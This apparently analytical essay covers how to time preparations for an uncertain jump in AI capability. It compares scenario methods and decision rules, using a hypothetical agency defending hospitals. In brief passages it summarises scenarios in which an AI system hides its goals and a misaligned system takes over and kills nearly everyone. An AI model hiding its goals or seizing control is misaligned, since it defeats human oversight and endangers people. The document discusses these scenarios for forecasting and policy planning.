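| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | Between 2025 and 2030 | AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities | Only in an annex | None | Giving governments a range of futures |
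| Karger and colleagues | Level of AI capability | By the end of 2030 | AI surpasses people at most tasks | No | Yes, from each group surveyed | Forecasting economic effects and comparing policies |

### Morphological analysis

The British government and the Centre for Future Generations both built their scenarios with morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists the uncertain factors, gives each a few possible values, writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones.

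Suppose the agency chooses three yes/no factors: whether AI automates AI research, whether the American and Chinese governments race each other to build advanced AI, and whether anyone can download powerful models. These give eight combinations. The Centre for Future Generations considered such a race unrealistic unless AI had automated AI research. Applying that rule removes the two combinations that have a race without automated research and leaves six. If downloadable models made little difference to hospitals in a world without automated research, the agency could merge the two remaining combinations for that world and write five stories.

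The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes/no ones, which give 512 combinations. Its researchers looked for pairs and triplets of values that did not fit together. This is much quicker than reading 512 descriptions, since a single forbidden pair removes 128 of them. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories. The British team's original 2023 exercise had five factors with two extremes each, or 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 update keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth factor, separate from how widely people use AI.

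The method relies on more judgment than it appears to. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers. The share of combinations that survive therefore does not measure how likely any outcome is. Another rule applies when there is no international treaty. It excludes any future in which one developer leads all others by at least a year and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, although both could be true if the leading developer were Chinese.

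Yes/no factors record whether something happens, but not when. The writers add dates later, when they turn each combination into a story, so nobody compares the dates systematically. The method could include dates as a factor. If the agency replaced "does AI automate AI research?" with its four branches (year 1, year 2, year 3 or no jump), it would have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the rule about races would still remove two. For the Centre for Future Generations, the same change would have doubled the number of combinations from 512 to 1,024, and most of its rules would still have applied.

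Its original 25 factors included a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of its research to superintelligence in under a month. The researchers dropped this factor from the final nine because they thought it mainly raised the chance of misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. For anyone with a long lead time, that is a poor reason to drop it, because the agency would have time to set up its repair service after the first signs of a year-long takeoff but not of a month-long one.

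### When every jump comes in 2029

In two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In two others, it continues at its recent pace. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, after AI begins to automate its own development.

If the agency is planning in December 2026, the start of 2029 is 25 months away. A service it approves now would be ready in December 2027. If it waited for the next yearly decision, the service would be ready in December 2028, still just in time. Because none of the five stories has an early jump, they give the agency no reason to start today. The American and European variant scenarios had the opposite fault, because the variant arrived too soon for slow measures to help.

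The stories also make it hard to separate the effects of a jump from everything else. The Government Office for Science scores each story from 1 to 5 on its six factors. From Transformation Economy, where progress continues, to Take-Off, the capability score rises from 3 to 5, but the security score falls from 4 to 1. No story combines a takeoff with good security, so a reader cannot tell how much of the extra harm comes from more capable AI and how much from neglected safety.

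Hospitals may be in danger even without a takeoff. In Open Frontier, general progress slows, but criminals and hostile states can use downloadable AI systems to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. A set of scenarios built around general capability could therefore classify the agency's worst year as a year of slow progress.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it kept only the three with continued or accelerating progress. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the open question was how the health system would use it. Leaving out the other scenarios may be fine for a discussion of how to adopt AI, but it would be a mistake in a decision about when to spend money, which needs a scenario with no jump.

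In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows and developers look for new kinds of model, one of which might succeed after 2030. The Office warns that this breakthrough might catch organisations off guard, though they might instead use the extra time to prepare. The warning appears in a short outlook to 2040, which gives no date for the breakthrough and does not describe what would follow.

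The agency could write the missing story itself by starting in the world of Slow Burn, where companies have cut back on safety research, and introducing the capabilities of Take-Off in 2031. It could then write a second version with the same early history but with the jump in 2034. The British team says the real future might move from one scenario into another, and recommends testing plans against sudden shocks.

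### Progress by a deadline

Karger and colleagues define their scenarios by what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

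On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s overall, but by 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario, where AI experts expected 5.3 per cent. In that scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall.

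The rapid scenario barely affects the overall forecast because economists think it unlikely. If it has a 14 per cent chance and brings growth of 3.5 per cent, an overall figure of 2.5 per cent implies an average of about 2.3 per cent in the other two scenarios. This is approximate because the published figures are medians. The economists were also very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study.

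A scenario that sets only a deadline for the jump leaves its date open, which makes the shorter-term forecasts hard to interpret. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth to average 3.3 per cent a year from 2025 to 2029. Suppose the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year until the jump. To bring the five-year average to 3.3 per cent, growth would have to be about 3.8 per cent a year after a jump at the start of 2027, but 6.5 per cent after one at the start of 2029. A jump during 2030 would still count as rapid progress but would not affect the average. Two economists could therefore give the same forecast while disagreeing widely about how much a jump would raise growth.

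Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the survey researchers' finding that only 5.2 per cent of the variance in the forecasts lies between scenarios. From this they draw one of their main conclusions, that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI and much less about how soon it will exist. That seems right for 2050, because it should matter little by then whether such AI arrived two or three years earlier or later in the 2020s. Some of the disagreement about 2030 might be about dates rather than effects, and the survey cannot separate the two.

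### Scenarios that move the date

Korinek's scenarios are the clearest example of varying the date. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers find better jobs, as with earlier technologies. In the second, AI gradually becomes able to do all human work over twenty years. In the third, it reaches that point within five years. In December 2023, he put the chance of each at more than 10 per cent.

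The two AGI scenarios end in the same place, so a government can compare them to see how the date affects its plans. Suppose that replacing taxes on wages with other taxes takes eight years. A government that starts at once finishes twelve years early in one scenario and three years late in the other. The probabilities are less helpful because, if the three scenarios cover every possibility, "more than 10 per cent each" means that any one of them could have a probability of nearly 80 per cent. This is enough information to justify considering all three scenarios, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

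Changing the date of AGI also changes what happens before it arrives. The three scenarios rest on a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. Capital makes the remaining workers more productive, while automation leaves them fewer tasks. If automation goes too fast, wages can fall well before machines can do everything. The five-year scenario is therefore harsher than the twenty-year scenario moved to an earlier date, because capital has less time to build up. Both scenarios assume gradual progress, at different speeds, so neither covers the case the agency fears, a long quiet period followed by a sudden jump.

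In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues come close to varying the date. They start from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. If progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. If it accelerates, each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. They call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary and try some other values.

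A simple formula reproduces all four of their dates, assuming about twenty doublings counted from August 2025. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after that is shorter than the last by a fraction *c*, then *n* doublings take 7 × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*)/*c* months.

| How much shorter each doubling is | Time for twenty doublings | Date of the accelerated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | 2027 |
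| 10% | 61 months | 2030 |
| 3% | 106 months | 2034 |
| No change | 140 months | 2037 |

Changing one poorly measured number moves the outcome by ten years. These four dates would have made a good scenario set for anyone with a long lead time. In the main text, however, the accelerated outcome arrives in 2030, the last year the study covers. The paper's extra variants change which abilities AI has, but not when it gets them. In one, AI reasons well but cannot retain what it learns, and in another it remains poor at physical work. Hobbs and colleagues do point out that progress could follow other timetables, such as continuing rapidly until 2027 and then stopping.

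### Dates inside a story

The Centre for Future Generations describes jumps on several dates, each in a different story. In the Take-off story, AI agents triple the pace of research at the leading companies in 2027 and do nearly all of that research by the summer of 2028. In Decentralised mayhem, an ending of the Plateau story, a very large training run unexpectedly succeeds in mid-2027. The stories also differ in who leads, how governments react and which models the public can download, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the date.

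The scenarios are better at showing what happens between a breakthrough and the first attacks. In Decentralised mayhem, a rival matches the new system within months and releases its version for public download, with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 researchers break the safeguards, and hackers soon have uncensored copies. The agency would have had about half a year of warning. If it had started its repair service on the day of the breakthrough, hospitals would still have gone without it for the first six months of the attacks.

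AI 2027 describes a single path in detail. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents that speed up its own research. In March 2027 it has a system better than the best human programmers, and around the end of the year it has superintelligence. The story splits in October, when officials and executives learn that the newest system is probably misaligned and have to decide whether to continue. In one ending they race ahead, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down, return to a safer design and keep control.

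A single-path story is good for working out causes. Writing AI 2027 meant deciding how many copies of each system the company could run, how much faster research would go, and what China would do in the same month. Others can then reuse these details. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, took AI 2027's estimate of available computing power as an upper limit for most of its own projections. When choosing which factors to track, it also drew on a single-path story written in 2021 by Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027.

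A single path is much less useful for deciding when to act. A reader who believed AI 2027's dates when it came out had 23 months before the superhuman programmer arrived. If their preparations took twelve months, they could have waited until the spring of 2026 to start. The two endings do not help with this decision because they diverge seven months after the programmer arrives and describe alternative responses to a jump that has already happened.

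The date in the title is also easy to misread. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year in their forecasts, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. With the agency's 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, the most likely single year is always the next one, but the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent only after a little over three years. A reader who mistakes the most likely year for the expected date may spend too much on being ready by then, and may wrongly dismiss the danger if the year passes without a jump.

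### Does vivid detail mislead?

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. A story with twelve steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only a 7 per cent chance. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. At a conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen, but the second group's average estimate was about three times as high.

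The invasion made the outcome easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. AI 2027 gives dozens of reasons, and so does the Take-off story from the Centre for Future Generations, which has named systems, worried employees and conversations between a president and a chief executive. The Centre and the British government both leave out probabilities, but this does not help if readers then judge how likely each story is by how well it is written.

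Detail can also make a jump seem less likely than it is. Take-Off, in the British set, includes an arms race, a partnership between the American government and the leading companies, and an AI system that hides its goals. An official who finds the hidden goals far-fetched may dismiss the whole scenario, including the jump, even though the jump doesn't depend on any of these details.

Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that detail gives critics assumptions to check, which vague scenarios hide. A critique of the forecasting model published alongside AI 2027 is good evidence for this. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected that one version of the model made task lengths grow to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where they started. The OECD's accelerating path has the same property, because if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one is 10 per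 cent shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. Critics could not have found this property in a scenario that said only that progress would be fast.

The Centre for Future Generations lists its assumptions before each story. Its Take-off story assumes that the computing power used to train the largest models grows more than fivefold each year. The Centre's description of its methods uses a yearly factor of 3.5 for the same story, and reduces it over time. Over three years, computing power would grow more than 125 times under the first assumption and at most 43 times under the second. Readers can see this mismatch only because the Centre published both figures.

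The reply is convincing for analysts, but most readers of a story do not check its calculations. A casual reader of AI 2027 gets the full force of the narrative and little benefit from the appendices. The agency can keep the benefit of detail and reduce the harm by asking its staff to estimate the chance of a jump in each year before they read any story. It can then give them two equally well-told versions of the same story, one set in year 1 and the other in year 3, so that vividness does not favour either date.

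### Starting on the day after

Crisis exercises deliberately fix the date. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, when the subjects were nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks. Participants play officials in a crisis that has already begun and decide what to do as events unfold. They then return to the present and discuss what their government should have done beforehand.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises apply the method to advanced AI. One scenario, Two Moonshots, concerns rival American and Chinese efforts to build AGI. Participants do not first have to agree on when, or whether, AGI will come. This leaves them more time to find out who has the authority to act and what information they lack.

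An exercise like this can reveal lead times that nobody had considered, although it can't establish when the agency should begin preparing. If the participants want outside engineers in hospitals within two days, but the contracts would take four months to negotiate, the agency can add the contracts to its list of preparations and knows it must start on them about four months before the engineers are needed.

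The agency could also run the exercise twice, with the same jump and the same attacks. The jump would come in month 6 in one version, six months before the repair service is ready, and in month 18 in the other, when the service has been running for six months. Separate groups should play the two versions, since anyone who has played one will know what is coming. If the group with a working service still spends the first day finding out who is allowed to call it in, the agency has a problem that an earlier start would not have solved.

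## Choosing what to do before the date is known

Once the agency has a probability for each of its four branches, it can compare three plans. It could set up the whole repair service now. It could pay now for a cheap first stage, mainly contracts and a small trained team, and complete the service only when a jump comes. Or it could wait and start from nothing after the jump.

The agency measures both spending and harm to hospitals in millions of dollars. The figures are illustrative. The complete service costs 30, whenever the agency buys it. A jump causes damage of 10 that no service could prevent, plus 5 for every month that hospitals go without the service. The first stage costs 8 and takes less than six months. Completing the service after that takes four months and costs 25, so buying it in two stages costs 3 more than buying it all at once.

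| Plan | Jump in year 1 | Jump in year 2 | Jump in year 3 | No jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation now | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| First stage now, completed when the jump comes | 63 | 63 | 63 | 8 |
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the jump comes in month 6, full preparation costs 70 in total: 30 for the service, 30 for six months without it and 10 for the unavoidable damage. The staged plan costs 63 whichever year the jump comes: 33 for the service (8 + 25), 20 for four months without it and the same 10 for the damage. No plan is best in every scenario, so the agency needs a rule for choosing.

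### Least expected cost

The most familiar rule is to multiply each cost by the probability of its branch and choose the plan with the lowest total. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, full preparation has an expected cost of 0.2 × 70 + 0.16 × 40 + 0.128 × 40 + 0.512 × 30 = 40.9. The staged plan comes to 34.8 and waiting to 48.8.

| Yearly chance of a jump | Full preparation | Staged plan | Waiting |
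|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 35.7 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| 20% | 40.9 | 34.8 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 53.8 | 56.1 | 87.5 |
| 80% | 63.9 | 62.6 | 99.2 |

Waiting is cheapest if the yearly chance of a jump is below about 6 per cent. The staged plan is cheapest from there to about 35 per cent, and full preparation is cheapest from 35 to about 74 per cent. Above that, the staged plan is cheapest again, because the jump will probably come in year 1, before full preparation takes effect.

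That last reversal may not hold, because it assumes that only the staged plan can be finished faster once the jump has come. If an agency already setting up the full service could also speed up for an extra 3 million, both plans would cost 63 million in the year 1 branch. Full preparation would then be cheapest whenever the yearly chance of a jump was above about 28.5 per cent.

Because forecasters have so often underestimated AI progress, the agency also tested a yearly chance of 50 per cent. Full preparation is better by 2.4 million at that chance, while the staged plan is better by 6 million at 20 per cent. An agency that considered 20 and 50 per cent equally likely would still choose the staged plan, which averages 45.5 million against 47.3 million for full preparation.

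The same table also shows the most a forecast could be worth. If the agency knew the date in advance, it would choose the staged plan for a jump in year 1, full preparation for a jump in year 2 or 3, and waiting if no jump was coming. Its expected cost would be 24.1 million instead of 34.8 million, so perfect knowledge of the date is worth about 10.7 million.

Most of that value comes from knowing whether a jump will come within three years, rather than in which year. Knowing only whether it will come within that time would save 9.3 million, while knowing only whether it will come in year 1 would save nothing, because the staged plan is the best choice either way. Other costs would give other results, but this calculation is worth doing before paying for a more precise forecast.

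Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost suits an organisation that has usable probability estimates and could survive its worst outcome. Under this rule, a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 million counts the same as a certain loss of 1 million. If losing 100 million would permanently close hospitals, the organisation should assign that loss a cost above 100 million or use a different rule.

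### Least maximum regret

A plan's regret in a branch is its cost in that branch minus the lowest cost that any plan achieves there. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across all branches is smallest.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | No jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation now | 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Staged plan | 0 | 23 | 23 | 8 | 23 |
| Wait | 37 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

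The staged plan again comes out best. The calculation uses no probabilities, which helps when the people who must approve the plan can't agree on any. The method also suits officials who will have to defend the decision afterwards, because critics will compare what they did with what would have been best in the branch that happened.

Ignoring probabilities can be expensive, though. Even if the yearly chance of a jump were 1 per cent, the rule would recommend the staged plan, with an expected cost of 9.6 million, over waiting, with an expected cost of only 3 million. Ignoring probabilities also makes the choice of branches matter more, because one far-fetched branch can determine which plan the rule recommends.

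Adding a plan that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes replacing the hospitals' most vulnerable equipment by month 18, for 31 million. This would prevent all damage from a jump in year 2 or 3, but a jump in year 1 would cost 101 million. The cheapest plan for years 2 and 3 now costs 31 million instead of 40 million, which raises the staged plan's largest regret to 32 million. The largest regret is still 30 million for full preparation, and it is 38 million for the new plan. Under the rule, the agency should therefore switch from the staged plan to full preparation because of a proposal it has rejected. Before relying on maximum regret, a planner should check whether adding or removing a plausible option changes which plan is chosen.

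### Acceptable results across many futures

Analysts use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, to look for a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures instead of the best plan for an expected one. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes using computers to stress-test plans against many plausible futures rather than to make better predictions. Analysts look for the conditions under which a plan fails, change the plan and test it again.

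The agency might decide that no outcome should cost more than 65 million. The staged plan meets this limit in all four branches, full preparation exceeds it only if the jump comes in year 1, and waiting exceeds it whenever a jump comes. But the agency is also unsure about the harm per month and the time needed to complete the service, so it varies those too. The staged plan stays within the limit as long as the monthly harm multiplied by the months to completion is no more than 22 million. The current estimates are 5 million a month and four months, which give 20 million. If completion took five months, or the harm were 6 million a month, the plan would exceed the limit after any jump.

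This is more useful than a ranking because it shows the agency what to fix. If the agency could shorten the completion time to three months by ordering equipment in advance, the plan would stay within the limit for monthly harm of up to 7.3 million, minus any allowance for the cost of ordering early. Full preparation is instead vulnerable to an early jump. With harm at 5 million a month, it exceeds the limit only if the jump comes before month 7.

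The result depends heavily on where the agency sets the limit. If the limit is 60 million instead of 65 million, the staged plan fails in all three branches with a jump, while full preparation still fails only in year 1. The method therefore suits organisations that already have a standard for other reasons, such as a legal duty to restore emergency care within a certain time, better than those that have to invent one for the exercise.

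Analysts also need to compare plans that each fail in some scenarios. One measure in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* is the fraction of scenarios in which a plan meets its requirements. With the limit at 60 million, full preparation passes in three of the agency's four branches, or 75 per cent. But given the branch probabilities, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing. Adding more branches for year 1 would lower the fraction without changing that chance.

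*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) asks whether choosing plans that do well in most futures tacitly depends on treating those futures as roughly equally likely, which is the kind of judgement this method is supposed to avoid. It also asks why a planner should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best plan by some measure that rewards robustness. A partial answer is that people who disagree about both probabilities and goals can still use a list of the conditions under which a plan fails.

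*Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015) deals with disagreement about goals, using an ecosystem with a threshold that nobody can locate. It argues against maximising expected utility, partly because a single scale often can't capture what different decision makers want. Instead, it keeps several objectives separate so that people can see the trade-offs. The agency could likewise report dollars spent and months without the service in separate columns, which would help anyone who objects to pricing harm to patients at 5 million dollars a month.

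### Keeping options open

Another approach is to prefer plans that leave good choices available for when more is known. The staged plan looks even better by this rule, because the agency could complete the service at next year's budget decision without waiting for a jump.

If year 1 passes without a jump and the agency then orders completion, the service will be ready in month 16, before a jump in month 18. The total cost would be 43 million with a jump in year 2 or 3, and 33 million without one. Leaving the first stage as it is would cost 63 million with a jump and 8 million without. Completion therefore saves 20 million if a jump comes but adds 25 million if none does, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a jump in the remaining two years exceeds 25/45, or 56 per cent, which is equivalent to a chance of one in three each year.

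The value of this option depends on what the agency expects to learn. If it learns only that the year was quiet, its estimate will barely change, and will probably fall. But suppose there is a one in four chance that new evidence will raise the yearly chance to 50 per cent, and that otherwise the figure will fall to 10 per cent. If the figure rises to 50 per cent, completing the service saves 8.75 million on average. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that the jump comes before the review, the option is worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 8.75 = 1.75 million today. That is modest, but the agency only has to hold a meeting to get it.

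Waiting uses up time, though people sometimes defend it as the flexible choice because it commits no money. An agency that did nothing until the review and then ordered the full service would have it in month 24, six months too late for a jump in month 18. Its total cost would be 70 million, compared with 43 million for an agency that had paid for the first stage.

Keeping options open suits a planner who expects useful evidence soon and can act on it quickly. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, the staged plan no longer has the lower expected cost if completion takes more than about six and a half months, or if the agency notices the jump more than about two and a half months late.

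### Does an unknown date call for caution?

So far the agency has been choosing how to prepare for a jump. Economists have asked a related question about everyday behaviour, whether the threat of a sudden, lasting change should make people more careful before it happens. They call such a change a regime shift, as when a clear lake turns murky and stays that way.

*Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) examines this with a model of a fishery. The manager chooses how much to catch, and a larger catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. With no threat of a regime shift, the manager should keep the stock where *G*′(*s*) = *r*. *G*(*s*) is the yearly growth of a stock of size *s*, *G*′(*s*) is the extra growth from leaving one more fish in the sea, and *r* is the interest rate. How the threat of a shift changes this advice depends on what the shift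 does and whether the manager can influence its hazard rate.

| Effect of the shift | Manager cannot influence the hazard rate | A larger stock lowers the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Catch more | Could go either way |
| The fish grow more slowly from then on | No change | Catch less |

Suppose a fish stock *s*, measured as a share of its natural maximum, grows at the rate *G*(*s*) = *s*(1 − *s*), and the interest rate *r* is 5 per cent. Without a threat, the best stock satisfies *G*′(*s*) = *r*, which gives 47.5 per cent of the maximum. If a collapse threatens at a fixed hazard rate λ of 0.2 a year, the condition becomes *G*′(*s*) = *r* + λ, and the best stock falls to 37.5 per cent, because the manager has less reason to leave fish in the sea when they may all be gone next year.

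If the shift only slows growth, and its hazard rate is fixed, the best stock remains at 47.5 per cent. In this model the manager can sell any surplus fish at the usual price immediately after the shift, so holding them beforehand costs nothing extra. The best stock is higher if keeping more fish lowers the hazard rate. Suppose the shift lowers the maximum stock by a quarter, and the hazard rate falls in a straight line from 0.4 with no fish to zero with a full stock. Polasky and colleagues' formula then gives a best stock of about 52 per cent.

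The result for a fixed hazard rate depends on being able to adjust instantly. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) studies pollution, which builds up and clears slowly. At an unknown date, a given amount of pollution suddenly becomes more harmful. Anyone who has let it build up will then have to live with it for years, so it makes sense to be cautious beforehand even if nobody can influence the date.

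An example using their equations illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, a tenth of the pollution clears each year, and the harm from a given amount of pollution quadruples at the shift. With suitable units, the best long-run level of pollution is 5 if no shift can happen and 2 after a shift has happened. Before the shift, with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the best level is about 3.1. If more pollution also raises the hazard rate, the best level is lower and can be below 2.

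Some earlier "doomsday" models assume instead that the shift ends all economic activity. With the same numbers, the best level of pollution before the shift then rises to 7. Everything after the shift is worth zero, however much pollution people leave behind, so the threat only makes the future count for less. De Zeeuw and Zemel warn against basing policy on such models, and the warning also applies to AI. The argument that people should enjoy the benefits of AI now, because a jump might end everything, assumes that nothing they do now affects either the chance of a jump or how bad things will be afterwards.

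A hospital that keeps connecting old equipment to its network is in a similar position to the polluter. It can't influence the date of a jump, but it is building a weakness it could not quickly remove, so it has reason to slow down now. AI developers may also influence the hazard rate, which gives them a further reason for caution.

De Zeeuw and Zemel also consider buying protection in advance, such as stronger dikes for a coastal country. Buying it at once is best if it is cheap enough to be worthwhile even with no pollution. If it costs somewhat more, the buyer should wait until pollution reaches a certain level, because protection is worth more when there is more to protect against. If it is too expensive, the buyer should never get it. In their model, protection works as soon as it is bought, so a buyer whose protection takes time to put in place has to decide earlier than the model implies.

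In the model, having the option to buy protection also makes it optimal to pollute more, even before anyone buys it. Hospitals that expect a repair service might likewise put off replacing old software. The agency could limit this by making basic maintenance a condition of using the service.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

Many organisations must decide which kinds of work to emphasise. A research funder, for example, can support work that would help if advanced AI came soon, or work that would help only if it came much later. If the funder divides its money only according to how likely each date is, it ignores how much other people will do.

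Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra unit of work is therefore worth about 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work anyone will do before the solution is needed. If AI comes late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem, so each unit of work matters less.

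In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the value of work on early AI relative to late AI is the product of three ratios, which compare how likely the two periods are, how well people can tell today which work will be useful, and how much work each problem will eventually receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

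The result reverses in his second model, which assumes that work done today attracts more people, so that a 1 per cent increase in effort now remains a 1 per cent increase permanently. The value of early work relative to late work is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The five estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first model gives a relative value of 0.46 instead of 3.3.

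The argument's structure has held up better than its numbers. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are now much earlier than they were in 2015. Someone who now considered the two periods equally likely would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, if nothing else had changed. But many more people work on AI safety now, so the other ratios have probably changed too.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns against focusing too much on an early date. Its writer puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. He recommends that governments do more to hedge against an early date, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may neglect slow projects. A book, for instance, takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative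 AI will arrive before then at one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

That discount is very sensitive to the yearly chance. A one-in-five chance over five years is only about 4.4 per cent a year. At the agency's 20 per cent a year, a five-year project would finish before the jump only a third of the time. But the agency's jump is a much smaller event than transformative AI, and a programme to train hospital security engineers might still be useful after it.

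It also matters whether work aimed at one date would help if the jump came at another. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. This seems right for the agency, since a repair team formed this year can still work in year 3, but engineers who qualify in year 5 can't help with a jump in year 1. The argument is less convincing for political campaigns. If a group warns of a jump next year and none comes, it may lose credibility and find that nobody listens ten years later.

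Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely a date is from how much good someone could do if that date were correct. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work on preventing AI takeover, it favours focusing on the earlier end of a two-to-ten-year range for researchers who can start immediately. It favours the later end for funders, because money is hard to spend well quickly and the community it considers has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years of such growth would multiply that community's resources by two to six.

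For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, the paper favours dates more than ten years away, partly because society is more likely to survive to benefit if the jump comes later. These conclusions rest on rough estimates. The paper's two estimators put the value of a future without takeover 29 and 54 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2027, but say they might have favoured 2027 on another day. Even if the estimates are wrong, two people with the same beliefs about the date can have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

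### Should early dates get extra weight?

Governments often hear that they should plan for an early date because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, dangerous systems might be in use without safeguards. If it came in 2050, they argue, the experts and testing facilities that governments had paid for would still be useful in the meantime.

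However, money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and badly written rules can obstruct the use of AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and nobody can count the inventions that were never made. The argument from unequal costs also sets no limit on preparation, since a sufficiently terrible outcome seems to justify any amount of it.

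The agency can use its table to decide where to stop. A measure that wastes *c* if no jump comes and saves *b* if one does is worthwhile when the chance of a jump exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). Compared with waiting, the first stage wastes 8 million or saves 37 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a jump within three years is at least 18 per cent. The agency estimates that chance at 49 per cent.

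Going on to full preparation costs another 22 million if no jump comes. It saves 23 million if the jump comes in year 2 or 3, but loses 7 million if it comes in year 1. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, this extra step has an expected loss of 6 million. Unequal costs therefore justify the first 8 million but not the rest. The calculation is much harder for catastrophes that nobody can price, but testing each extra step separately still helps.

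Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that are valuable whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and channels for international coordination. They distinguish these from measures that make sense only for certain dates, such as strict near-term safety rules if AI arrives early, or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it arrives late. Planners should state their assumptions about the date openly and revisit them.

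They also recommend different timing for different fields. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before the systems are released, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research should be steady, because stopping and starting is wasteful. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments can't postpone building the systems that deliver it, because that takes years.

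The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports similar advice from a meeting of about 80 officials and experts in Washington in September 2025. They favoured "no-regrets" actions that don't require a confident date, and the options that followed include contingency plans, arrangements for sharing information with AI developers and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. "Low regret" would be a more accurate label, because an action has no regret only if it is the best choice in every scenario, as keeping offline copies of patient records may be. A new coordination centre costs money that a government would wish it had saved if no jump occurred. The more accurate label would also remind planners to compare an action's cost with the alternatives.

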